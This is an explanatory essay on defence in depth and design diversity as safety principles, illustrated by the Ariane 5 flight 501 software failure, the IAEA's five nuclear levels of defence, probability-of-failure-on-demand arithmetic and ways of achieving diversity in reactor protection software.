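# Defence in Depth and Diversity as Safety Design Principles

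## Redundancy and common-cause failure

Defence in depth and diversity are design principles for systems that must keep working, or stop safely, when parts of them fail. Designers of nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants, cars and computer networks rely on both. Defence in depth means placing protections one behind another, so that if one fails the next can still work. Diversity means making protections different in kind, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat several of them. Both principles build on the simpler idea of redundancy, in which a spare takes over when the first unit fails, and both address the problem that spares sometimes fail together. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is a well-documented example of such a failure.

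### The loss of flight 501

On 4 June 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket launched from Kourou in French Guiana, flew normally for about half a minute, then veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and its movement through space. Each had its own laser gyros, accelerometers and computer, but the two had identical hardware and ran identical software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a "hot" standby. The main computer, which steered the engine nozzles, took its data from the active unit and would switch to the standby if the active one failed.

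The standby unit's computer shut down 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern over the connection that normally carried flight data. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data, calculated a large deviation that had not occurred, and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow. At about 39 seconds, aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

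Both computers had stopped because the same conversion failed. The software tried to convert a value called horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the value was too large. Horizontal bias rises with horizontal velocity and indicates how precisely the measuring platform is aligned before launch. It had no use after lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let the alignment routine run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not require a fresh alignment of 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so its horizontal bias rose faster.

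The developers had checked for this kind of mistake and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent, reasoning that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal bias. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board judged that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the problem.

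### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, such as a defect in a component or a design. An error is an incorrect state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

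The fault on flight 501 was the unprotected conversion, which had lain dormant through years of Ariane 4 launches until the new trajectory activated it. The overflow was the error, and the failure came when each unit stopped supplying attitude data. The failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so losing both units was a fault in the flight control system, whose failure destroyed the rocket.

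An error can sometimes be handled before it causes a failure. The Ariane 501 software detected the overflow, but its specification required it to respond to any exception by reporting it, storing the details, and shutting down the processor. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board regarded the shutdown as fatal because the unit could not recalculate the rocket's attitude after a restart. It suggested that the computers could have continued sending their best estimates instead. The supplier had followed the specification, which reflected what the board called a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down and handing over to the spare is sensible when a chip breaks, but here it disabled two computers whose hardware was working.

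### What a copy protects against

A system has redundancy when it has more than one way to perform a function, whether or not the ways are identical. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides redundancy into active, where all the items do the work together, and standby, where some are kept in reserve. A channel is one of several complete paths from sensor to action that perform the same function. Engineers also use the word for a path through a single stage of the system, so each sensor in a group of three pressure sensors is a channel of the sensing stage. In that sense, the two inertial units on Ariane 5 were two channels for measuring attitude.

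Identical channels protect well against random hardware failure. Parts wear out, corrode and crack, but two parts of the same design usually fail at different times because what breaks one does not affect the other. A spare of the same make is therefore nearly as useful as one of a different make.

A design fault is present in every copy the manufacturer makes. It causes systematic failures, which recur whenever the triggering conditions do, until someone changes the design. All software faults are design faults, since code does not wear out. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) state in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that identical copies of a program, given identical inputs, offer no protection against a fault in the program. For example, a second copy of the Ariane software could only repeat the first one's overflow.

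Identical channels have proved adequate, however, against software faults that appear only under rare combinations of internal state and timing. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults "elusive". A program that hits one may well succeed if it returns to an earlier saved state and tries again. "Solid" faults, which reappear whenever their conditions do, need channels with separate designs. The Ariane fault was solid, and the board reproduced it in simulations using the real trajectory.

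A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several components fail. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the usual causes. For example, a technician who sets three redundant sensors wrongly with the same faulty instrument defeats the redundancy as thoroughly as a software bug would. Some authors, including Ashmore and colleagues, say "common-mode failure" instead, but strictly the two terms differ. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces the international definition, under which common-mode failures are those that occur in the same way, whatever their causes. Two valves that stick shut, one from rust and one from dirt, therefore have a common-mode failure but no common cause.

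Ariane 5 was not the only such failure. Ashmore and colleagues describe one at NATS, the British air traffic control company, where a latent software fault shut down the primary flight server and then the secondary server, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In June 2020, the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had run for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another observed case. Such a record is evidence that the triggering condition is rare, but not that one of the three computers would keep working when it occurs.

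### Probability of failure on demand

Many protections, such as a reactor's shutdown system or a fire pump, sit idle until they are needed. The natural measure of their quality is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that they do not act when needed. Multiplying the pfd by the frequency of demands gives the frequency of unprotected events. In an example from NTNU, a fire breaks out every 20 years on average and the pump has a pfd of 0.02, so a fire would occur without a working pump once every 1,000 years. The pump also has a chance of about 0.03 of stopping partway through a three-hour fire, which raises the frequency of unprotected fires to one every 400 years.

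Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, argue that software can have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) even though its failures are systematic. Their reason is that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, and the sequence of failures a user meets is still uncertain. Their model starts from the set of all demands that could arise. The program always handles some of them correctly and always fails on the others. Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the pfd is the total probability of the demands on which the program fails.

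The model also explains why a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on its environment. Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 used practically the same software, but the values of horizontal bias that would make it fail were outside the range of Ariane 4 trajectories by an adequate margin and certain to occur on Ariane 5's normal trajectory. One pfd required in practice was 0.0001, for the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England. The British regulator later accepted 0.001, after a study showed that the plant's risk would still be tolerable.

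### Voting, and the arithmetic of independence

A redundant system needs a rule for combining its channels. In one-out-of-two operation, either channel can trigger the protective action, so the function fails only if both channels fail. Three shutdown valves in series on one pipeline form a one-out-of-three arrangement, because any one of them can stop the flow. In two-out-of-three voting, the system acts when at least two of the three channels signal a need for action, so it still works if any one channel fails.

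Suppose each channel has a pfd of 0.001. The chance that both channels of a one-out-of-two system fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the failures are independent, A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing, so the second factor is also 0.001 and the product is 0.000001, or one in a million. A two-out-of-three system fails when two or three channels fail. If p is the pfd of one channel, the probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.000003, which is three times that of a one-out-of-two system. The advantage of two-out-of-three voting is fewer false alarms. If each channel has, at a given moment, an independent chance of 0.01 of signalling danger when there is none, a one-out-of-two system trips needlessly with a probability of about 0.02, and a two-out-of-three system with about 0.0003. This difference can decide which system to use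 in a plant where every shutdown is expensive and some carry risks of their own.

All these figures depend on the second factor in the product, the chance that B fails when A has failed. Each channel's pfd stays at 0.001 throughout the table, and only this factor changes.

| Chance that B fails, given that A has failed | pfd of the one-out-of-two system |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent failures) | 0.000001 |
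| 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 (every failure shared) | 0.001 |

If only one in ten of A's failures also disables B, the pair is a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if the channels failed independently. In the bottom row, the second channel adds nothing, and more copies would not help either.

It is tempting to assume that channels fail independently because this makes high reliability much easier to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's pfd is below 0.001, a tester needs roughly 3,000 representative demands in a row without a failure. For 0.000001 the number is about 3 million, which is out of reach for most systems. If two channels did fail independently, a tester could avoid the longer test by testing each to 0.001 and multiplying the results.

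### Three meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" causes much confusion. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that early writers on fault-tolerant software described "independent" teams writing "independent" versions in the hope that these would fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition.

In independent development, two teams work separately, perhaps with different tools, and do not see each other's code. This keeps one team's misunderstanding from spreading to the other, but it cannot correct an omission in their shared specification. If two separate teams had written the Ariane inertial software from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory, both could have judged it safe to leave the horizontal bias unprotected.

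Physically separated channels have their equipment in different rooms, with different power supplies and no path by which a fire or short circuit in one can reach another. iTeh Standards' *EN 62340:2010* (2010), a summary of a European nuclear standard on common-cause failure, uses "independence" in roughly this sense, as a requirement on redundant channels that stops a failure from spreading between them. The Ariane units were adequately separated in this way. Each had its own sensors and computer, and neither damaged the other, but they still failed within a twentieth of a second of each other.

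Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant components gives the probability that they all fail only if their failures are statistically independent. Separate teams and separate rooms are meant to achieve independence but do not guarantee it. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independent failure hard to justify and rarely if ever correct. In experiments, failures of separately written programs were quite strongly correlated, although several versions together were still much more reliable on average than one.

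After flight 501, the European Space Agency announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the alignment function would be switched off after lift-off and that a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor. It also announced wider software reviews and more realistic tests. These measures remove the known fault and make the response to unknown ones less drastic. They do not include a second unit of a different design, so two identical units can still share any fault the reviews miss.

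Defence in depth protects against common-cause failure by placing a further protection behind the first, so that losing every channel of the first does not by itself cause an accident. Diversity makes the channels, or the protections, different from one another, so that a cause that defeats one is less likely to defeat the rest.

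## Defence in depth: protections in succession

The fullest statement of defence in depth is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report on nuclear plants by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers usually call it INSAG-10. It defines the principle as a "hierarchical deployment of different levels of equipment and procedures" that keeps physical barriers effective between radioactive material and people or the environment. Because the definition includes procedures as well as equipment, operator training is part of defence in depth.

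### Barriers and levels

A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers. The solid fuel holds most of the radioactive products of fission. Metal tubes, called cladding, enclose the fuel. The vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water form the third barrier, and a containment building encloses all of these.

Designers began with barriers alone, but INSAG judged that these were not enough because nothing protected the barriers themselves. If the cooling fails, for example, the fuel overheats and damages its cladding, and a molten core can then damage the vessel and the containment, so one event threatens all four barriers in turn. The levels of defence are the equipment, procedures and people that prevent this by controlling the reactor's power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material.

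The difference matters most when a plant is shut down and workers have opened some of the barriers for maintenance or refuelling. INSAG-10 cites risk studies in which the frequency of core damage during shutdown is of the same order of magnitude as during operation, although a reactor spends far less time shut down. For years, designers had planned the levels mainly for full power.

### The five levels

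INSAG arranged the protections in five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails. In the table, "design basis" means the accidents that designers assume in advance and show the plant can withstand.

| Level | Objective | Main means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Coolant pipes of proven material, with margins beyond the expected loads |
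| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and surveillance systems | A relief valve that opens when coolant pressure rises too far |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Accident management and additional equipment | Filtered vents that relieve pressure in the containment |
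| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | Off-site emergency response | Sheltering, evacuation and control of foodstuffs |

A stuck relief valve is an example of how an event passes from one level to the next. The valve opens to bring coolant pressure back to normal, which is a Level 2 action. If it then sticks open, cooling water escapes and the plant has a loss-of-coolant accident, which the Level 3 safety systems must handle. If those fail too, the staff use whatever still works. INSAG gives the example of feeding the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, from any available source of fresh water.

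INSAG gave prevention priority because a plant becomes less predictable the further it moves from normal operation. Designers therefore use pessimistic assumptions at the first three levels, while planners at Levels 4 and 5 rely more on best estimates. INSAG also ruled out using accident management to excuse poor design at the earlier levels.

The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), a manual for plant operators and regulators, describes two ways to separate Levels 3 and 4. They differ on where to put the equipment for accidents that go beyond the design basis but have not melted the core. One puts it in Level 3 and the other in Level 4, though the equipment can be the same.

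### Keeping a failure from spreading

INSAG set the general condition that an equipment or human failure at one level, or a combination of failures at more than one level, must not spread and weaken later levels. It called the independence of the levels "a key element" in meeting this condition.

Independence requires more than preventing failures from spreading between levels, because a single cause can affect two levels at once. A fire or an earthquake, for example, can start an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Against fire, INSAG asked for prevention, detection, and fire zones that physically separate the redundant lines of the safety systems.

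As with redundant channels, independence keeps the reliability required of each protection low enough to check. Suppose a disturbance occurs once in ten years and must not lead to core damage more than once in 100,000 years. A single protection would need a pfd of 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 failure-free demands to show with 95 per cent confidence. Two protections that failed independently would need a pfd of only 0.01 each, which takes about 300 failure-free demands for each. INSAG made the same argument without numbers. It said that where several levels are independent, moderate reliability is enough and operating records can confirm it. Where the levels are few or dependent, each must be more reliable, and data to confirm that reliability become scarce.

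According to the IAEA manual, the levels cannot be fully independent, because some hazards affect several levels, some equipment has to serve more than one, and human factors affect them all. The IAEA therefore requires independence "as far as is practicable", and particularly emphasises separating the Level 3 safety systems from the equipment for dealing with a melting core. INSAG was especially concerned about staff taking a wrong action, rather than omitting a right one. It considered such errors a likely trigger of common-cause failures and cited the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

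INSAG also conceded that independent levels are not feasible against every event. Its example is the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, the steel vessel that holds the core. Emergency cooling works by keeping water around the fuel, and a burst vessel cannot hold water. The IAEA manual lists the failure of such a large component among the events that could damage the core promptly and breach the containment soon afterwards.

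INSAG's substitute was "several levels of precautions", such as the choice of materials, extra design margins, periodic inspection and siting. These overlap usefully, since an inspector may find a crack that the manufacturer missed. Apart from siting, though, all of them act before the vessel breaks, and none would stop the accident afterwards, so in effect protection depends almost entirely on Level 1. The IAEA now calls the aim "practical elimination", which requires a designer to show that the event is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. For large components, the evidence includes metal with as few defects as possible, tolerance of the defects that remain, and knowledge of how they grow. A low calculated frequency is not enough on its own.

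### From trenches to five levels

Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traced the term "defence in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to keep the enemy from breaking through. The NRC's use of the metaphor goes back to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

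Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found the idea applied to reactors in a March 1956 letter from the acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. Without using the term "defence in depth", the letter called for identifying the possible accidents, making them improbable, and protecting the public through containment and isolation if one happened. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, cited the commission's 1957 study of major reactor accidents, WASH-740, as an early statement of the principle. The lines of defence in that study were the reactor vessel and the container around it, both barriers in INSAG's later terminology.

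Before the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted, defence in depth generally had three levels: conservative design, control of operation, and engineered safety features.

Studies of severe accidents found that in most cases there is "a substantial period of time" before core damage can no longer be prevented, which trained staff could use to save the core or limit the damage. Accident management, now Level 4, grew out of this finding. Chernobyl drew attention to long-term contamination and off-site planning, which Level 5 covers. INSAG had described five levels by 1988, and the IAEA strengthened its requirements again after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident. The list of levels grew largely because accidents exposed gaps in it, so it may still be incomplete.

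### Hard cases

Drouin and colleagues observed that the NRC's definitions of defence in depth are inconsistent. Its strategic plan describes "successive compensatory measures", while its glossary describes "multiple independent and redundant layers". They asked whether several redundant trains (parallel sets of equipment) within one system count as layers, and the two wordings allow either answer. INSAG-10 gives a clearer test, because each of its levels has its own objective and applies when the plant is in a worse state than at the level before.

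By that test, four identical channels in one trip system, which shuts the reactor down, make up a single layer. All four monitor the same condition and vote on the same action at the same time. If the system fails to trip the reactor, none of the four has a further function. INSAG placed this kind of redundancy inside Level 3, as a way to make that level's safety systems reliable. A standby channel is a less clear case because it acts only after another has failed. But it takes over the same task before the plant's condition has changed, as the spare inertial unit on Ariane 5 was meant to do, so it also belongs to the same layer. Some authors use a looser test. Drouin and colleagues give a ship with four engines as an example of defence in depth in engineering, but under the stricter test this is redundancy.

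Two identical locks on one door are harder to classify, but they are better counted as redundancy in a single barrier. A burglar who picks one lock still has to get past the other, much as radioactive material that escapes the cladding still has to get past the coolant boundary. But both locks hold the same door at the same time, so one kick that splits the door defeats both. Two doors with a corridor between them would be two barriers even if the locks were identical, although a burglar who could pick the first lock could probably pick the second. An alarm that brings a guard would be a separate layer, because it acts once the door has failed.

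Successive protections therefore need not be of different kinds. The IAEA's later glossary definition makes this less clear by describing levels of "diverse" equipment and procedures, a word INSAG's definition does not use.

INSAG included evacuation plans in defence in depth because one of the concept's stated objectives is to protect people when the barriers are not fully effective. Such plans may seem to fall outside the definition, since they protect no barrier, but they fit the idea of succession because they matter only after everything inside the plant has fallen short. INSAG held that dismissing off-site plans would be inconsistent with defence in depth even where the earlier levels are expected to work.

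### Must there be depth whatever the figures show?

An opponent of that last position may ask why the plant still needs an evacuation plan, or even a containment, if engineers can calculate that a release is extremely unlikely. The calculation is a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each would get past the protections.

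*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) sets out two answers. It consists of a letter to the NRC's chairman from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of expert advisers, and a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers. The committee complained that officials had used "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defence in depth to resist changes that risk analysis supported, such as changes to the limits on leakage from steam generator tubes.

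On the structuralist view, depth is a requirement on the structure of the plant and its rules. Designers meet it by repeatedly asking what would happen if a given barrier or safety feature failed. Containment and emergency planning are therefore required, however unlikely they are to be used. The committee attributed this view to plant designers in general, and Sorensen and colleagues judged that practice up to then had followed it. INSAG leaned the same way, treating numerical targets as a guide for checking a design and never as the only criterion.

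On the rationalist view, engineers add depth to make up for uncertainty and gaps in the analysis. They set numerical goals, calculate whether the plant meets them, estimate how far the calculation could be wrong, and add protections accordingly. Sorensen and colleagues expected this view to provide the stronger theoretical foundation in the end. The committee asked for a justification, as quantitative as possible, that each measure added for depth is both necessary and sufficient. It acknowledged that, on a strictly rationalist view, a plant could conceivably meet its goal for large early releases without a containment.

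Both the structuralists and the rationalists had evidence for their views. Sorensen and colleagues noted that the structuralist approach had imposed excessive burdens in some cases and had also missed dangerous accidents. One was a break that lets reactor coolant escape through a connected system outside the containment, which therefore cannot hold it. Engineers identified this accident only when they carried out PRAs. The fire assessments of the time counted against the rationalists, because they left out smoke damage and relied on subjective estimates of how many fires would be large enough, and in the wrong place, to damage the cables of redundant systems. The committee's remedy was to prescribe protections wherever the analysis was that weak.

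The dispute depends on how well analysts can estimate what their models leave out. According to INSAG, PRA handles some things poorly, including common-cause effects, software reliability and the influence of the organisation. Even on rationalist premises, these weaknesses are a good reason to keep a containment that seems unnecessary from the figures, but a weaker reason to keep every detailed requirement.

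Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the NRC would keep the structuralist view at the top level, requiring a balance between preventing core damage and limiting its consequences, and use the rationalist view for the details. They admitted that neither view gives a reliable way to tell when there is enough defence in depth. Drouin and colleagues record that a 2007 NRC proposal for licensing future plants also combined the two approaches.

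### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors have made the question practical. These compact units, several of which may share a site, contain less radioactive material than large plants and make more use of passive safety features, such as cooling that needs no pumps. Some designers claim frequencies of core damage and large early release about ten times lower than INSAG's goals for new large plants, which are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per year respectively. Some also want to build closer to towns, for example to supply district heating.

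In the SMR Regulators' Forum's *Report from Working Group on Defence-In-Depth* (2018), regulators agreed that defence in depth is valid for small modular reactors. INSAG reached the same conclusion in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-28, 2024). It kept all five levels as the starting point but allowed the measures at each to vary with the hazard. It also warned against wording that might let designers think they could "eliminate" a level, partly because, as INSAG had cautioned in 1996, frequencies much below 1 in 100,000 per year would be difficult to validate.

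The usual definition of Level 4 assumes that the core can melt, but the concept of core melt does not apply to some designs. INSAG would let a designer argue this only with an in-depth analysis and a new definition of what Level 4 should do. It did not extend the argument to Level 5, which concerns the protection of society more than the design of the plant and has to allow for the unexpected. Emergency measures could still be small where a plant-specific assessment shows a small hazard.

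A reactor module that is safer on its own can lose part of that advantage by sharing a site and facilities with other modules. Several modules may have a common control room, reactor pool or spent fuel pool, and a single earthquake or flood could strike all of them. If a regulator has set the limits for one module, the failure of two or more together could have unacceptable consequences off the site. INSAG therefore asked for analysis of the whole site. Compactness can also lead designers to use one system for several purposes, which may weaken the independence of the levels of defence within a module.

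### Checking that the levels are complete

Designers can check whether anything is missing from the five levels by using the IAEA manual's method, first published in 2005 and revised in 2024, which is based on diagrams called objective trees. The top of each tree shows a level's objective and the barriers it protects. The layers below show, in order, the safety functions that must keep working, the challenges that could disrupt each function, the mechanisms that could produce each challenge, and the provisions that could prevent each mechanism.

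In one example, the function is to prevent a dangerous surge in the nuclear reaction, and the challenge is an insertion of reactivity, meaning a change that speeds up the reaction. One mechanism is the accidental withdrawal of a control rod, which slows the reaction by absorbing neutrons. The provisions include a limit on how fast rods can move, monitoring of their position, a core that naturally counteracts a rise in power, and a fast shutdown system. Other mechanisms, such as accidental dilution of the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant, have their own provisions.

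The developers built the trees from the top down, and a reviewer works through them from the bottom up. The reviewer compares each listed provision with what the plant has, judges whether the provisions together block the mechanism, and then judges whether the challenge can still arise. A missing provision is acceptable if others compensate for it, but the reviewer has to justify the omission. The 62 trees cover topics from siting to emergency planning.

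The method also shows that the levels share many safety principles. Of the 53 the manual assigns to them, 44 apply to more than one level, and 26 apply to all of Levels 1 to 4, including quality in manufacture and construction. Poor quality control could therefore weaken four levels at once, even in a plant where every provision appears to be in place.

The IAEA describes the trees as the only practical method currently known for a comprehensive check of this kind. They do not measure how well a provision works, rank provisions by importance, or set a threshold for "enough", so two competent reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same plant. The method also does not account for the drawbacks of added provisions, which can make a plant more complex to operate and introduce new ways to fail.

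## Diversity: different means of doing the same job

Diversity is the use of deliberately different redundant means to perform the same function, whereas plain redundancy can use identical ones. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty. Designers can't remove a fault they don't know about, so they build the second channel differently and hope that it lacks the same fault.

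Diversity also differs from physical separation. The two Ariane 5 units were separated but identical, so the same software fault stopped both. Two different computers in one cabinet might survive such a fault, but one fire could destroy both. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), also known as NUREG/CR-6303, gave the NRC a way to analyse computer-based protection systems. According to Preckshot, engineers working on reactor instruments had concluded by the late 1970s that physical and electrical independence was "the beginning, not the end" of concerns about common-cause failure. With the older analogue electronics, engineers could usually assume that any common-cause failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion, but software made that assumption unsafe. Preckshot also warned that diversity cannot replace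 independence, because two different channels that depend on each other may still fail together.

### Six types of difference

Preckshot divided diversity into six types and ranked the ways of achieving each one by how much they contribute.

| Type | What differs | Reactor example | Most effective form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, install or maintain the channels | Different technicians calibrate the redundant sets of instruments | Different companies |
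| Design | The approach to the problem, in hardware or software | An analogue system backs up a digital one | Different technologies |
| Software | The programs, written by different groups for the same purpose | Two separately designed programs calculate when to trip the reactor | Different algorithms, logic and program structure |
| Functional | The physical function that provides the protection | Control rods and injected boron can each stop the reaction | Different physical mechanisms |
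| Signal | The quantity that the sensors measure | Pressure and neutron readings can each reveal a pressure surge | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects |
| Equipment | The hardware that does a similar job | Steam turbines drive some emergency cooling pumps and electric motors drive others | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs |

Boiling-water reactors provide an example of signal diversity, because a surge in pressure also raises the number of neutrons. The pressure collapses some of the steam bubbles in the water around the fuel, which speeds up the nuclear reaction. Measuring water level and coolant flow with the same kind of pressure-difference sensor is a weaker form of signal diversity, since a flaw in that kind of sensor would affect both readings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes several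 pumps in boiling-water reactors that can replace lost cooling water. Two of them run on steam, so a power cut that stops the motor-driven pumps need not stop them.

The types of diversity overlap. For example, choosing processors from two different families also forces programmers to use different compilers, the tools that translate a program into machine instructions. Preckshot ranked programming language last among the software differences because modern languages share most of their features. Among the human differences, Preckshot ranked using a different company first because management controls engineers' resources and working culture. But a company new to reactor protection might make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

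An assessor still has to decide when two systems differ enough. Preckshot considered an analogue system and a digital one to be clearly diverse. Two digital systems with different computers from different manufacturers would also need either some difference in software or some difference in function and signals. If the same developer built both on similar equipment, the software would have to differ, and so would either the function or the signals.

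The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) acknowledged that plant owners found this guidance hard to apply. Owners typically concluded that human diversity was the only type they could be fairly confident the regulator would accept. Nobody had documented which combinations were enough, so the Commission grouped acceptable ones under three headings: analogue with digital, two distinct digital technologies, and two variants of one technology, such as different microprocessors. It also split equipment diversity into manufacturer and processing hardware, which made seven types. The Commission has kept revising its advice to reviewers, most recently in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

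### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

The six types of diversity describe where two channels differ. In their 2004 paper on security, Littlewood and Strigini looked instead at how designers try to create those differences and the best result designers could achieve.

Separation means removing as many shared influences as possible, for example by using separate rooms or separate programming teams. At best, the channels then fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect separation to achieve this, because some influences always remain. Both channels face the same demands, and a demand that one team finds hard to program for is often hard for the other.

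With forced diversity, designers accept that some influences are unavoidable and try to make them affect each channel differently. They might require two teams to use different algorithms, so that a demand that is difficult for one is easy for the other. In theory, this can make the pair more reliable than if its channels failed independently. If no demand makes both programs fail, a one-out-of-two pair never fails. Designers have no clear guide to how much a particular requirement will improve reliability, but a mathematical model by Littlewood and Miller shows that, in some conditions and with other things equal, forcing diversity can only help.

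Tailored diversity is forced diversity guided by knowledge of where each channel is weak. Suppose half of the demands on a pair of sensors come when the plant is cold and half when it is hot. Sensor A misses 1 in 100 cold demands and 1 in 10,000 hot ones, and sensor B has the opposite pattern. Each has an average pfd of about 0.005, so independent failures would give the pair a pfd of about 0.000025. However, one of the two is always in the temperature range where it is more reliable, so if nothing except temperature links their failures, the chance that both miss a demand is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 0.000001, which is 25 times lower. Two copies of sensor A would have a pfd of about 0.00005, twice the figure for independent failures, because both are weak in the cold.

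Tailored diversity again aims for a pair that never fails, though Littlewood and Strigini thought this might be unattainable because every protection lets something through. They extended tailoring to defence in depth, where each layer should be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Designers of duplicated software rarely try to tailor the programs to particular kinds of fault.

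### Apparent diversity

Products that look different can still share the same fault. Two suppliers may buy the same printed circuit board from one manufacturer and sell it under their own names, so a plant that buys from both has only one design. Preckshot gave this as the extreme case of a more common problem, which is that many computers from different makers contain the same chips.

Relays, which are electrically operated switches, provide a less obvious example. A "de-energise to trip" circuit shuts the reactor down when its current stops, while an "energise to trip" circuit needs current to shut it down. A loss of power therefore trips the first and disables the second, and engineers once counted this difference as useful diversity. Experience showed that it was less effective than they had supposed, even with relays. Preckshot was even more doubtful about claiming it for computers,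 because a programmer can reverse an output with one extra instruction. If the program has wrongly calculated that the reactor is safe, the reversed signal conveys the same wrong answer.

Two programs with no code in common can still share an error that comes from their specification, as two separately written Ariane programs could have done. Separate teams are more useful when the specification is ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, describe an experiment in which two teams interpreted the same specification differently, and the disagreement exposed the ambiguity. A plain error or omission may not produce such a disagreement.

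Separate specifications based on different physical measurements reduce this risk but do not remove it. If one channel measures temperature and the other pressure, both may still need a digital filter to smooth their readings, and the two designers may make the same mistake in it or take it from the same software library. Both channels could then misread signals that vary in a particular way. Designers may also be unsure how the reactor would behave in rare conditions, which would affect both specifications.

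For this reason, a claim that two things are diverse means little unless the threat is specified. In their security paper, Littlewood and Strigini discussed the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the address that belongs to a name. One writer had credited the servers with "complete diversity", largely because they were in different places. The claim is fair for local floods and fires, since separate accidents are extremely unlikely to disable all 13. However, distance does not protect against a bug that all the servers share, and an attacker who found one could disable the whole set with little extra effort. Two servers in one room running different software may survive such a bug, but one flood would destroy both.

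### Practices for seeking diversity in software

Managers can require two teams to work differently, but they cannot dictate that the resulting programs fail on different demands. In their 2000 report for British nuclear operators, Littlewood and Strigini described how one could lead to the other. Different ways of working should produce programs with different structures. These should contain different faults, which should cause failures on different demands. Only this last difference makes the system safer, and any step can produce less difference than intended. For example, faults that look unrelated sometimes cause failures on the same demands.

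There is little statistical evidence for any one practice. To measure its effect, researchers would have to produce many versions of a program at great expense, and the result might not hold for the next project. Most recommendations therefore rely on reasoning about how people make mistakes, with some support from experiments.

The basic practice is to keep the teams apart. People make different mistakes at the same task by chance alone, so two teams are usually better than one. Separation helps much less against a mistake that almost everyone makes. If 90 per cent of teams would make a particular mistake, two separate teams would both make it 81 per cent of the time.

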